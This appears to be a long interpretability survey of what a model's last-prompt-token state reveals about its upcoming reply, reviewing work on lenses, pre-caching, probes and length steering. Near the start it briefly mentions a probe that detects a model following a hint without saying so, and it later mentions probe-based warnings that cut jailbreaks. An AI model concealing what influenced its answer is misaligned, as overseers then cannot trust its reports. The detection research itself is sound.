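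*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the J-lens ranked the correct answer lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested, whether the average used 30 or 150 sequences. Gurnee and colleagues also found the J-lens worse than the logit lens through most of Sonnet 4.5 at predicting the next token, a task they did not design it for. But the GPT-2 post reports that the J-lens also did worse on a task where it should do better according to the theory behind it. Gurnee and colleagues worked mainly with large models and do not know whether small ones have a comparable J-space.

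Nanda considers the J-lens useful for suggesting hypotheses about a model's behaviour but less so for confirming them, and expects it to produce false positives. A reader who commented on Nanda's review tested the lens on Qwen2.5-7B, using it to detect when the model had followed a hint without saying so. The lens raised no false alarms on control prompts. It scored 0.746 at detecting the behaviour, against 0.690 for a text-only baseline that used word counts, but this margin was smaller than the one the reader had set in advance as the standard for success.

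## Why information about the reply collects at the last prompt token

A lens can show words at the last prompt token that the model will write much later, if at all. Yet the model only has to choose one token there. Four claims together offer an explanation of why the state at that position contains information about the rest of the reply:

1. The last prompt token can attend to the entire prompt.
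2. Its top-layer state fixes the probabilities of the first reply token.
3. Those probabilities depend on decisions, such as whether to comply or decline, that also govern the rest of the reply.
4. During training, errors on later reply tokens also adjust what the model computes at this position.

The first two reasons follow from the architecture. The other two depend on what models write and how they learn, and they are only partly true.

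### What sets this position apart

The causal mask lets the last prompt token attend to every token before it, but several other positions can attend to almost as many. In the 17-token prompt about France, the question ends at position 12. The five tokens after it, an end-of-turn marker and the assistant's header, are the same for every question. Positions 12 to 17 can therefore all attend to the complete question, and so can every token of the reply.

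Position 17 is different because the model computes the first reply token from that position's top-layer state alone. Suppose a model begins its refusals with "I" and its other replies with "Here". The top-layer state must then differ between the two cases along a direction that affects the unembedding matrix's output. A linear probe can find that direction too, so it can predict a refusal even if the model has computed nothing about the reply beyond its first word.

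This argument works only if the first token depends on the decision. If a model writes "I can help with that" as often as "I can't help with that", it can produce the "I" before the network has determined which one will follow. The first three claims then give no reason to expect the top-layer state to contain the decision.

Language models often begin with words that would fit almost any reply. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) gave Qwen3-14B captions of images and asked it to imagine the scenes, using its thinking mode, in which it writes out its reasoning before it answers. The text typically began with a preamble such as "Okay, the user wants", then repeated the prompt, recalled relevant facts, and only then described the scene. Choosing the first token of such a text takes very little information about the answer. If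 researchers can still predict the answer from the last prompt token, the information must be there for some reason other than choosing the first token.

### Two routes to the later text

The state at the last prompt token can affect the rest of the reply in two ways. One is through the first reply token, which the model reads at the next position like any other token. That token carries little information, at most about 17 bits with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and far less when the opening is predictable. If two different top-layer states lead to the same token, the difference between them is lost.

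The other route is the key-value cache. Each layer turns the state that enters it into keys and values, which the model can use when it processes later tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, the cache holds 65,536 numbers for the last prompt token, or about a million bits if each number is stored in 16 bits.

The state that enters layer 1 is the token's embedding, which is the same in every chat prompt, so the first layer's keys and values contain nothing about the question. The keys and values of layer 32, the last layer, come from the state after layer 31. No layer reads the state after layer 32, so the cache contains nothing computed from it. Whatever the last layer writes at this position can affect later text only through the choice of the reply's first token. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, leave out the top layer for this reason when they collect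 the states through which a prompt affects later tokens.

A probe that predicts reply length from the top-layer state is therefore using a state that later tokens cannot read. The same information may well be present a few layers lower, where the model can cache it for later tokens, because the residual stream carries earlier writes forward. Researchers who want to know what later tokens could use should probe those lower layers.

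### Later tokens can read the whole prompt

Each new token can still attend to the cached keys and values of every prompt token, as *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) and *Beyond Speedup* (2026) both describe, so the last prompt token is not a bottleneck. If the fifth token of the reply about France depends on the country, an attention head at that position can attend to "France" directly. The last prompt token accounts for only a seventeenth of this prompt's cache, and would account for a thousandth in a prompt of a thousand tokens.

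Only the first reply token's probabilities have to pass through the last prompt token's state. The model could recompute everything else at each later position. After a dangerous request, for example, the second reply token could depend on the request and on the first reply token, "I". The state at the last prompt token would still predict the refusal, because both depend on the request, even if no later position used that state. Activation patching can help show whether later positions use that state or the model recomputes the information.

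Reusing earlier work saves layers for later tokens, since each token passes through a fixed number of them. If position 17 has finished some calculation by layer 10, later tokens can read the result at layer 11 and use their remaining layers for something else. If they started from the prompt's words instead, they would have to use their own layers to repeat the calculation. Training could therefore favour doing such work early.

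### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two reasons why a state might help with later tokens. *Pre-caching* means the model computes something at one position because it will be useful at later positions, even if it is irrelevant to the next token. *Breadcrumbs* are features the model computes for the next token that also happen to help with later ones.

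To see how training could produce pre-caching, imagine that each position i had its own copy of the weights, θᵢ. If ℓⱼ is the prediction error at position j, the total gradient is

Σᵢ ( ∂ℓᵢ/∂θᵢ + Σⱼ₎ᵢ ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ ), where the inner sum runs over all j > i

The first term improves position i's own prediction. The inner sum changes the computation at position i to reduce errors at later positions, and this signal can travel back only through attention. If the reply has 100 tokens, the last prompt token gets one term of the first kind and 99 of the second. Every earlier prompt token also gets terms of the second kind, so those terms alone do not favour the last one.

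Wu and colleagues remove the inner sum in what they call *myopic training*. A myopic model can still attend to earlier positions, but training treats the states there as fixed, so it doesn't adjust the computation at one position to improve predictions at later ones. Myopic training prevents pre-caching but still allows breadcrumbs. The resulting increase in loss, which they call the *myopia gap*, measures how much pre-caching helps.

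### A task that requires pre-caching

They first built a task on which pre-caching should pay off. At each position n, a two-layer transformer receives a random number xₙ and the result of a coin flip that comes up heads with probability p. On tails, the right output is simply xₙ. On heads, it is

sin(10xₙ₋₁) + sin(10xₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀)

A model never needs the sine of the current number at the current position. But if it computes that sine in the first layer anyway, the second layer only has to add up ten existing sines when the coin comes up heads, instead of computing all ten at once.

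Ordinary models learned to compute the sines early. Their loss, divided by p, was between 0.003 and 0.096, whereas myopic models scored between 0.97 and 1.26. A model that always outputs zero scores 1.26. Linear probes could recover the current number's sine from the state after the first layer, but the sines of earlier numbers only after the second. The probes could not have computed the sines themselves, because a number and the sine of ten times that number have almost no linear correlation.

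When p is 0.01, about 90 per cent of the sines the model computed never contribute to any output, because none of the next ten coin flips comes up heads. A state can therefore contain information for later tokens that those tokens don't use.

### Pre-caching in ordinary text

The effect was much smaller in natural language. Wu and colleagues trained several versions of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, on 4.6 million passages of up to 64 tokens:

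| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| Trained only for the present prediction, with the ordinary model's earlier states | 3.26 |
| No access to earlier tokens | 5.33 |

Access to earlier tokens lowered the ordinary model's loss by 2.05. The myopic model kept 1.93 of that reduction, or 94 per cent, although training had not shaped any of its states to be useful to later positions. It did better than the ordinary model at the start of a text but fell behind as the text grew longer.

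A small gap doesn't prove that the ordinary model does little computation for later tokens. That computation could make the prediction at each position much worse while improving later predictions by about as much. The third model in the table tests this, because it can use every position for the present prediction while still reading the ordinary model's states for earlier positions. It did only 0.02 better, so computing for later tokens worsens the ordinary model's present predictions very little. Wu and colleagues conclude that breadcrumbs explain most of what happens in small language models.

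Pre-caching mattered more in larger models. Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters were trained further, once in the ordinary way and once myopically, and the gap between the two versions grew steadily from the 70-million-parameter model upwards. These models had all gone through ordinary training first, so part of the gap may come from the difficulty of adjusting to myopic training. But passages of 64 tokens leave little room for preparing a long reply, and the largest of these models is tiny by current standards, so the experiments may well underestimate pre-caching in today's chat models.

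Wu and colleagues also trained GPT-2 to multiply numbers and found signs that pre-caching explains the useful computation models do on filler tokens, which have no content of their own. The markers in a chat format are similar. At positions 13 to 16 of the France prompt, the format already determines the next token, so the model can predict it without using the question. Computation done there to prepare the reply would barely affect its prediction of the next token.

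### A third source of features

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) add another explanation, *circuit sharing*, in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*. A transformer uses the same weights at every position. If it learns to compute a feature because the feature helps predict the next token at some positions, it will often compute the same feature at positions where it has no immediate use. For instance, a model might learn to represent "this is a refusal" because that helps in the middle of refusals, and then compute it at the last prompt token as well.

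Rofin and colleagues studied a model trained on the moves of the board game Othello. The next token has to be a legal move, and many squares on the board have no effect on which moves are legal. The model represented those squares too, though less accurately than the ones that mattered. When the researchers traced these representations back through training, they found that the signals from pre-caching and circuit sharing had contributed to them, while the signal from the immediate next move had made no measurable contribution.

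Rofin and colleagues also repeated the myopic experiment with very small models and children's stories. The loss was 3.29 with myopic training and 2.53 without, a far larger gap than Wu and colleagues found for GPT-2. Their method seems to have been stricter, which may explain part of the difference. Wu and colleagues let later errors adjust the matrices that turn earlier states into keys and values, while Rofin and colleagues describe blocking the signal before it reaches those matrices. Parts of speech and grammatical roles were about as easy to recover from the myopic models as from the ordinary ones, so simple syntax doesn't require pre-caching. A feature that tracks how far into the story a token is did depend on pre-caching.

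Retraining a large model this way would cost too much, so Rofin and colleagues used an approximation for Gemma 2 2B. They removed one feature at a time from the state at one position and compared the effect on later predictions with the effect on the next one. A high ratio of the first effect to the second suggests pre-caching. They then fitted linear maps that predict words up to five tokens ahead and checked which features these maps relied on. Features with high ratios contributed less to the maps than other features did, which they call strong evidence for breadcrumbs.

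That evidence concerns specific words a few tokens away. A feature that affects the reply's length, or whether it will end in the right answer, would do little to help a linear map predict the fifth word from now, so pre-caching could still matter for properties like these.

### How far ahead the prompt's states reach

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues measured how much a prompt's states reveal about each later step of the output. They trained small models with the architecture of GPT-3 Small. A second network compressed all the prompt's states below the top layer into a single code from a fixed list, and another did the same for the top-layer state behind each output token. They estimated the *mutual information* between the two codes by counting how often each pair occurred together. Mutual information is how much knowing one code reduces uncertainty about the other. They preferred this method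 to a probe because a probe can add computation of its own.

The results depended on the task. Some models learned to continue sentences from an artificial grammar, where local rules mostly determine the next token. In these models, the prompt's states were most informative about the first output token. Ten tokens later, the mutual information had dropped to about a fifth of its initial value.

Other models received a randomly ordered list of connections between points and had to write a path from a fixed start to a fixed goal. In these models, the amount of information about later steps remained high. On short paths, the prompt's states contained more information about the second intermediate point than about the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compare this to a person solving the puzzle backwards from the goal.

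Each puzzle had two correct paths and a decoy. On short puzzles that the model solved, the prompt's states shared 7.6 times as much information with the correct path the model didn't write as with the decoy. The ratio fell to 1.45 on long ones. So the states contained information about an answer that the model could have given but didn't, and anyone predicting a reply from them has to account for this.

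All these figures come from models trained the usual way, to predict the next token. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also trained models to predict several tokens ahead at once. These models solved more of the long puzzles (85 per cent against 60), and their information about the grammar faded slightly more slowly, but the researchers found no consistent difference between the two kinds of training. Next-token training was enough to produce states containing information about what comes much later when the task required it, as we would expect if later errors shape earlier computation.

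These measurements cover the whole prompt, so they don't show how much of the information was at its last token. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues came closer to measuring that in another experiment, on an eight-layer model trained on web text, by dividing the preceding text into blocks of 16 tokens. The most recent block shared the most information with the top-layer state that determines the next token, and most of that information came from the block's final position. But this result is about the next token, and the final position has to contain the information for that anyway. Mutual information is also a kind of correlation, and Ustaomeroglu and colleagues do not treat it as a direct measure of planning.

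### What the state determines in principle

In one sense, the state at the last prompt token contains the entire reply. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that two different prompts almost never give exactly the same top-layer state at their last tokens, so the state identifies the prompt. If the software always picks the most probable token, the prompt determines the reply, including its length and whether it is correct. The state then determines the reply too, but it holds no more information about the reply than the text of the prompt does.

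The proof takes two prompts and treats the squared distance between their last-token states as a function of the model's weights. This function belongs to a class of very smooth functions, called real-analytic. Unless such a function is zero everywhere, it is zero only on a set so thin that randomly chosen weights have no chance of landing in it. One set of weights that separates the two prompts is enough to rule out the first possibility:

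- If the prompts end in different tokens or differ in length, the weights can switch off everything except the embedding and position, which already differ.
- If the first difference comes earlier, the weights can make one head at the last position attend almost entirely to it.

Two chat prompts of the same length end in the same marker, so they need the second construction. Nikolaou and colleagues also show that gradient descent cannot move weights from a random starting point into the thin set.

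They also compared the last-token states of 100,000 real prompts, about five billion pairs, and found no two alike in any of the models they tested. In Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 after the last. For two smaller models, they took the ten prompts with the closest states and added every possible next token to each. This gave more than 343 billion pairs per model, and none matched.

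But the theorem assumes exact arithmetic and gives no minimum distance between the states. In *Transformers need glasses!*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) prove that some pairs of prompts have arbitrarily close states. If two sequences differ only in that one repeats the last token once more, the difference between their final states shrinks towards zero as the sequences grow, provided that positional information fades with distance. Real models use low-precision numbers, so the two states eventually become identical. When Barbero and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 for the last digit of a long row of ones ending in a zero, it started to answer "one" at about 300 digits.

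*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) connects this collapse to the more general problem of the states of different tokens mixing too much in deep networks or long texts. It interprets the large share of attention that many heads give to the first token as a way to limit this mixing.

### What can be read from the state in practice

Even without rounding, a difference between two states may be very hard to interpret. Nikolaou and colleagues can recover a prompt exactly, but they use the states at all its positions. Their method works from left to right, trying candidates for each token until one reproduces the state at that position. For a ten-token prompt and a vocabulary of 128,000, this takes at most 1.28 million attempts. With only the last state, there would be about 10⁵¹ possible prompts to check, and Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method to future work. Słowikowski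 and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, recovered 97.5 per cent of ten-token prompts exactly from GPT-2, also using the states at every position.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2025), in *Rep2Text*, tried to reconstruct a text from the last token's state alone. They trained a small network to convert that state into a few input vectors for a second language model, which then wrote a reconstruction. On 16-token passages from Wikipedia, this method recovered roughly half the words. The reconstruction was nearly perfect for a passage that introduced the actor Phil LaMarr with a date of birth. For a passage about films submitted to the 37th Academy Awards, the reconstruction had the right award category but gave the 80th ceremony instead of the 37th, and 14 films instead of 18.

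The word-overlap score, where 1 is perfect, was lower for longer texts. For Llama 3.1 8B, it fell from about 0.60 for 8 tokens to 0.36 for 64. For the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, it fell from 0.46 for 16 tokens to 0.30 for both 128 and 256. The topic was preserved much better, with a score of at least 0.68 even for the longest texts. The most readable states of Llama 3.1 8B were in layers 10 to 15 of 32.

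The system did far worse when Zhao and colleagues trained it on states paired with unrelated texts, so it wasn't relying only on general knowledge of Wikipedia articles. But it can still use that knowledge to fill gaps. For example, if a state indicates "American actor", several of the surrounding words are easy to guess, so the share of recovered words probably overstates how many the state contains separately.

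Some of what a prompt implies becomes easier to read from the model's states only after the model has begun to write. Wang and colleagues measured how similar the model's states were for different captions and how similar the corresponding images were according to a vision model, then scored how well the two sets of similarities agreed. The average of the model's states over 128 generated tokens scored 0.410. The average over the prompt's tokens scored only 0.184, although the prompt already contained the captions. That was about as high as the best single states near the end of the prompt scored.

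These were top-layer states, and the prompt's states agree best with the images in the middle layers, so the comparison probably understates the prompt's agreement. The score also measures how a whole set of captions is arranged, not whether one state contains a particular fact. Still, no state from a single generated position scored as high as the average of the states from all of them, which suggests that the information is spread across the reply. In another test, Wang and colleagues turned off the thinking mode and started the reply with "Let me recall what I know". Agreement with the images rose sharply during that phrase, before the model had written anything about the scene.

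## What the last prompt token's state predicts about the reply

Researchers have used single states to predict the next few tokens, the next paragraph, and reply attributes such as length or the final answer. To judge such a prediction, we need to know how accurate guessing would be and how the software chose the tokens. *Greedy decoding*, which always takes the most probable token, gives each prompt a single reply. With random sampling, the same state can lead to a reply of 150 tokens one time and 220 the next, so some error is unavoidable.

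### The next few tokens

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) measured how much one state reveals about tokens beyond the next one. They used GPT-J-6B, a 28-layer model without chat training, with greedy decoding. They took the state at the last token of each of 1,000 test passages, which averaged 535 tokens. This last token was ordinary text, not a chat marker. They only used passages for which the model predicted the next token correctly.

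Given "Madison Square Garden is located in", for example, the model writes "New York City". The state at "in" has to contain enough information to produce "New", but it may also contain information about "York" and "City". Pal and colleagues tested this in four ways. They trained one linear map to turn the state into scores for a later token, and another to turn it into the top-layer state that produces that token. In the other two methods, they transplanted the state into the last position of an unrelated prompt and let the model continue. One method used a generic phrase as the prompt, and the other used ten vectors trained to make the model produce the later tokens.

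| Method | Second token | Third token | Fourth token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear map to token scores | 27.5% | 19.4% | 14.7% |
| Linear map to a later state | 29.2% | 19.0% | 15.8% |
| Transplant into a generic phrase | 20.8% | 30.0% | 36.5% |
| Transplant into trained vectors | 48.4% | 43.7% | 46.9% |

These results are from each method's best layer. For comparison, Pal and colleagues counted which tokens tend to follow which in 900,000 documents. Predictions from these counts were right about the second token 20.1 per cent of the time.

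The transplants' accuracy did not fall steadily with distance, because the model also received the actual tokens in between. To predict "City", it received the transplanted state and the words "New York". For the second token, where accuracy was 48.4 per cent, it received the state and the first new token. The linear maps used only the state, and their accuracy roughly halved between the second and fourth tokens. They may underestimate what the state contains, though, because they miss any information that only a nonlinear method could extract.

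Accuracy also rose sharply with the model's confidence. With the trained vectors, accuracy for the second token was 26 per cent when the model's confidence was below 30 per cent, and 95 per cent when it was above 90 per cent. Accuracy on names of several tokens, such as "New York City", was 44 per cent, slightly lower than on text in general, so the method does not work mainly on such names.

### The next paragraph

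In *ParaScopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tried to recover a whole paragraph from the states at the blank line between two paragraphs of a reply. They generated the replies with the chat version of Llama 3.2 3B at a temperature of 0.3, which makes the choice of tokens only slightly random. The blank line comes later than the last prompt token but resembles it, because the token has no content of its own and a new stretch of text follows.

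One of their methods copies the states at all layers into a blank line in an otherwise empty prompt, then lets the model write up to 128 tokens. The other trains a linear map from the states to a vector of 1,024 numbers, which a separate model called SONAR turns back into text. Pochinkov and colleagues compared the results with the real paragraph by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction:

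| How the text was produced | Similarity to the real paragraph |
|---|---|
| Empty prompt, no information | 0.20 |
| Transplanted states | 0.43 |
| Empty prompt plus the paragraph's first five tokens | 0.50 |
| Linear map and SONAR | 0.55 |
| Fresh continuation of the full text | 0.82 |

Even with the full text, the model scored only 0.82, because sampling can produce a different paragraph each time. The states were about as informative as the paragraph's first five tokens.

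The texts revealed the subject much better than the details. A language model graded 76 per cent of the texts from the linear map as being at least in a related subject area, compared with 4 per cent for the empty prompt. But only 3 per cent shared moderately detailed content with the real paragraph. The transplanted states did better on this measure, at 15 per cent, although they often missed the subject entirely. Fresh continuations of the full text reached 79 per cent.

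To find out when this information appears, Pochinkov and colleagues transplanted states from several positions around the blank line in texts generated by Gemma 2 9B. Each text had two paragraphs on different topics, such as blockchain and Mayan architecture. Similarity to the second paragraph averaged 0.12 for states before the blank line, 0.48 at the blank line and 0.65 after it. They conclude that the model focuses mostly on the paragraph it is about to write. However, a state from the middle of a paragraph makes the model continue that paragraph, so it could contain information about the next one that this method misses.

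Pochinkov and colleagues also used the linear map on states at the newline after the prompt to predict an outline of the whole reply. The predicted outline matched the real one's subject at least moderately well in 54 per cent of cases, but only 24 per cent shared even minimal details. They compared these scores with those of outlines written from the full reply, but not with a chance level. So for this small model, the state at that newline predicted roughly what the reply would be about and little else.

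### Attributes of the whole reply

An outline is hard to predict. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) instead predicted one attribute at a time. They define an attribute as a rule g that takes a finished reply y and returns a number or a category. For reply length, g counts the tokens. The probe must predict g(y) from the state at the last prompt token, before the model has written anything.

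To keep the first reply token from revealing the attribute, Dong and colleagues discarded stories with an animal in the first two words and replies that opened with the chosen option. They studied six attributes:

| Attribute | What the prompt asks for | Chance level |
|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | A reply to a general instruction | No correlation |
| Number of reasoning steps | A step-by-step solution to a maths problem | No correlation |
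| Which animal appears | A sentence that adds an animal to a story | 25% (four animals) |
| Which option the model chooses | A short explanation, then an answer | 20% (five options) |
| Whether the answer is correct | An analysis of a medical or science question, then an answer | 50% |
| Whether the model judges a claim correctly | A short discussion, then a verdict | 50% |

They used greedy decoding with the chat and base versions of four models: Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2 7B. The probes were small neural networks with one hidden layer of 1 to 1,024 units. Accuracy levelled off at only around 8 units for the last two attributes in the table, 16 for length and reasoning steps, and 32 for the animal and the chosen option.

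Dong and colleagues present the scores as charts. For the chat models, the predicted lengths and step counts clustered around the true values. The correlations for base models were weaker but still positive. For the other four attributes, the probes did better than chance on both kinds of model.

The probes also worked on prompts from a different source, though less well. For example, a probe trained on GSM8K's school-level maths problems could predict the number of steps for competition problems from MATH. This suggests that the probes don't depend entirely on the quirks of one dataset. But they could be using cues that both datasets share, such as problem length, if longer problems need more steps. Dong and colleagues did not compare the probes with a text-only baseline.

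To get more examples, the researchers also cut replies off a few tokens before the attribute became visible and added the states from those points to the states from the last prompt token. A state just before "parrot" in "a chatty parrot" probably reveals the animal more clearly than the state at the last prompt token does, so the scores may overstate what a probe can predict before the reply begins.

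### Predicting only when the probe is confident

A probe that is right 70 per cent of the time can still be useful if we know which predictions to trust. In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) trained linear probes on the last prompt token's state at layer 18 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, and used only the probes' most confident predictions. They don't say whether decoding was greedy or sampled.

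In the main test, the model had to explain its reasoning before it answered a question. In one example, it had to choose between two statements about osteoclasts, a type of bone cell. The prompt ended in "Explanation:", and the reply opened with a general description that fitted both options. The probe had to predict at that final colon which option the model would eventually choose. Across eight collections of multiple-choice questions, the probes always did better than the 50 per cent expected by chance with two options. They were right 88 per cent of the time on ARC's science questions, but much less often on some other collections.

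Ashok and May then set a confidence threshold, using a method based on *conformal prediction*, a family of techniques for controlling error rates. They ran the probe on validation prompts it had not trained on and chose the lowest threshold at which at least 90 per cent of the predictions at or above it were right. Suppose the probe gives its top choice a probability of at least 0.8 on 400 validation prompts and is right on 360 of them. If no lower threshold also reaches 90 per cent, they set the threshold at 0.8. On a new prompt, the system uses the probe's prediction if its probability is at least 0.8, and otherwise lets the model reply as usual.

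Conformal prediction can guarantee an error rate if new prompts resemble the validation prompts. But the standard guarantee covers all prompts, whereas this threshold depends only on accuracy among the confident predictions. In practice, accuracy sometimes fell below the target, to 84 per cent in one case.

Across 27 classification datasets, which also covered sentiment, topics, toxicity and fact-checking, the system reduced the number of times the network had to run by 65 per cent on average. The smallest reduction was 4.7 per cent. Accuracy rose by 0.46 percentage points on average, and the largest drop was 1.34 points. Accuracy can rise because the probe tends to mispredict the model's answer on questions the model would have got wrong, so the mispredicted answer is sometimes correct.

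When Ashok and May trained the probes on other datasets for the same type of task, the saving rose to 81 per cent, but the average loss of accuracy was 2.3 points. So the probes were confident more often on unfamiliar data, despite being less accurate.

They also predicted several other kinds of behaviour. In one test, the model had to reason about a question and then decline if it was unanswerable. In another, it had to refuse malicious requests:

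| Behaviour | Share of prompts with a confident prediction |
|---|---|
| Declining unanswerable questions (KnownUnknown) | Over 15% |
| Declining unanswerable questions (SelfAware) | 44% |
| Refusing malicious requests (WildJailbreak) | 83% |
| Breaking a required JSON format | Over 8% on two datasets, none on a third |
| Giving a low-confidence answer | Typically about 4% |

The confident predictions were right more than 90 per cent of the time for declining and refusing, and at least 84 per cent of the time for the JSON format. These figures are hard to judge without knowing how common each behaviour is, because always guessing the more common outcome can also be right most of the time. The conference version of *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* reports that a warning system based on such probes reduced successful jailbreaks, in which a user gets around a model's safety training,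 by 91 per cent.

Ashok and May also tested how early in the prompt these predictions become possible. For one set of reading-comprehension questions, probes on states from the first quarter of the question did little better than chance. Accuracy then rose steadily and jumped at the last few tokens. Part of this rise is unavoidable because the causal mask prevents early states from depending on answer options that come later.

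The probes were slightly less accurate when the reply was longer, and their results were close to chance when predicting whether the model's answer would be wrong. Ashok and May suggest that a probe can only use knowledge the state already contains, and when a model gets a question wrong, its state may lack the knowledge needed to detect the mistake. However, Dong and colleagues did better than chance on a similar task.

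### Reply length

Reply length is convenient to study because anyone can count it exactly. A company that serves many users can also run its hardware more efficiently if it knows which replies will be short. Xie et al., in *Predicting LLM Output Length via Entropy-Guided Representations*, predict length from a model's states for this purpose, and report an error 29 per cent lower than the best earlier method's on their benchmark.

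Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, tested how much of this information a linear probe can extract from chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Olmo 3 7B and Mistral 7B. The probe received the last prompt token's states from all layers side by side. They sampled the replies at a temperature of 0.7.

Their baseline always predicts the dataset's median length, which is the best possible constant guess. For Llama on GSM8K, the baseline was off by 58.7 tokens on average and the probe was off by 42.3. Across five sets of natural-language questions, the probe's error was between 0.57 and 0.88 times the baseline's. The probe had a lower error than the baseline for every model and dataset they report.

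Some of the remaining error comes from sampling. Merzouk and colleagues generated ten more replies to each GSM8K test prompt and compared each reply's length with the median of the other nine. The average difference was 34.8 tokens, so even someone who knew a prompt's typical reply length would be wrong by about that much. The probe closed 69 per cent of the gap between the constant guess's error and this practical limit, compared with 34 per cent for a text-only baseline.

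The probe also made errors that sampling cannot explain. When the prompt asked the model to count from 0 up to a number no greater than 300, that number determined the reply's length. The probe's average error was still 29.7 tokens for Llama and 135 for Mistral, compared with 5.3 and 35.9 for counting down. This may be partly because the probe had only about 300 training examples for each counting task. These results suggest that a linear probe can miss information that the prompt contains.

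Merzouk and colleagues left out replies that reached a limit of 1,024 tokens. This removed less than 1 per cent of Llama's GSM8K replies but between 31 and 37.5 per cent of its replies to OpenThoughts, a set of problems that require long reasoning. The results therefore don't show whether a probe could predict that a reply will be very long.

Models' own estimates of their reply lengths are much less accurate than the probes' predictions. Dong and colleagues asked chat models to estimate the number of tokens before answering, and gave base models examples with the correct counts. The base models' estimates had almost no correlation with the actual lengths, and those of most chat models did only slightly better. Dong and colleagues interpret this as a gap between what the states contain and what the model can report. However, the comparison favours the probes, because they were trained on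 many examples of the model's real reply lengths. The estimates also came from a separate run with a different prompt, and asking for an estimate may change the reply.

Adding a direction that predicts reply length to the residual stream can also change that length. Merzouk and colleagues took the part of a probe's weights that applies to layer 24 of Llama 3.1 8B and added multiples of this vector to the residual stream at every position while the model solved GSM8K problems. The probe was trained on states from throughout the reply. Replies averaged 227 tokens without steering, and 155 and 283 tokens at the two ends of the steering range they considered usable.

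Pushes at other layers had less predictable effects. At layer 8, a small push toward longer replies made them shorter, while a push of the same size at layer 16 made 67 per cent of them reach the token limit. Merzouk and colleagues chose layer 24 after seeing the results, and did not check whether a random vector would also change the length. They stress that the experiment doesn't show that the model normally uses this direction to determine when a reply ends, so they avoid calling their results "planning". Dong and colleagues use that word for any attribute a probe can predict.

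In *Length Representations in Large Language Models*, Moon, Choi and colleagues also report changing a model's internal activity to adjust output length, in their case by scaling particular hidden units. They found that attention was critical in determining length.

### How predictions change as the model writes

At the last prompt token, the software has not yet randomly chosen any of the reply's tokens. States during the reply can also contain information about the tokens chosen so far. To measure how much this information helps, Merzouk and colleagues trained another probe to predict the number of remaining tokens from the states at any position in the reply. They compared it with a countdown from the prediction at the last prompt token. If that prediction is 200 tokens, the countdown predicts 150 after 50 tokens.

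The table gives the average error in tokens over all positions in Llama's replies:

| Dataset | Constant guess | Countdown | Probe at every position |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 70.2 | 44.0 | 36.6 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 151.2 | 123.3 | 109.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 172.5 | 123.3 | 123.6 |
| OpenThoughts (long reasoning) | 187.8 | 129.1 | 131.5 |
| TriviaQA (short facts) | 61.1 | 60.9 | 50.1 |

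Across all models and datasets, the probe did better than the countdown by more than one token in 13 of 20 cases, including all six for Mistral. The two were within one token of each other in two cases, and the probe did worse in the other five. So the states in the middle of a reply usually add information to the initial prediction, but on some tasks the state at the last prompt token was already about as informative.

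When tested on a different dataset, probes trained on natural-language questions also beat that dataset's own constant guess in 29 of 44 cases, whereas probes trained on the counting tasks did so in only 2 of 28. A probe can succeed on a counting task by using any direction that tracks the number in the prompt, and that direction may be unrelated to reply length in other datasets.

Unlike the countdown, the probe's estimate can rise partway through a reply. Merzouk and colleagues looked at the 55 places in Qwen3-4B's GSM8K replies where the model wrote "Wait", which often means it is about to reconsider an answer. On average, the estimate rose by 72.8 tokens at "Wait" and fell by 0.7 at comparable positions. In one reply, it rose from 71 to 277 tokens when the model was about 800 tokens from the end.

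The jump may mean that the model's states reflect the extra work to come. But the probe may also have learned that "Wait" tends to occur well before the end, and raised its estimate because of the word alone. The comparison positions contained other tokens, so the experiment can't separate these explanations.

Dong and colleagues applied their probes at evenly spaced points in the reply, both in the story task, where they stopped before the animal's name, and when predicting the correctness of answers to medical questions. In both tasks, accuracy was high at the beginning, fell in the middle and recovered towards the end. They suggest that the model first represents the reply as a whole, then represents mainly individual words, and finally has generated enough text for the attribute to become clear.

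This dip may be partly due to the probes. Their training data included the last prompt token and points shortly before the attribute appeared. If states in the middle of a reply represent the same information along different directions, a probe trained on few of those states would do worse there.

For some attributes, a probe may respond only after the behaviour has begun. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) examines this for replies that get stuck in a loop. On Apertus and Llama models, the probes usually raised an alarm before the loop started. On a Mistral model, they detected 99 per cent of the failed replies, but the first alarm typically came after the loop had begun. A high detection rate therefore doesn't mean that a probe can predict a problem.

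### Layers and model size

Information about later text is often easiest to find in the middle layers. In GPT-J, the trained-vector method of Pal and colleagues predicted the next token best from the last layer, but predicted the token after it best from the middle layers. This fits how the key-value cache works, since what the last layer writes at one position is not available to later tokens.

Pochinkov and colleagues got a similar result by mixing states from two runs. In both runs, the model had to write a paragraph about cleaning a house, followed by one about either kidney disease or monster trucks. At the blank line between the paragraphs, they took the states of the lower layers from one run and those of the upper layers from the other. The topic of the new paragraph depended mostly on layers 25 to 35 of 42. The last layer also had some effect, which they attribute to its direct influence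 on the first token.

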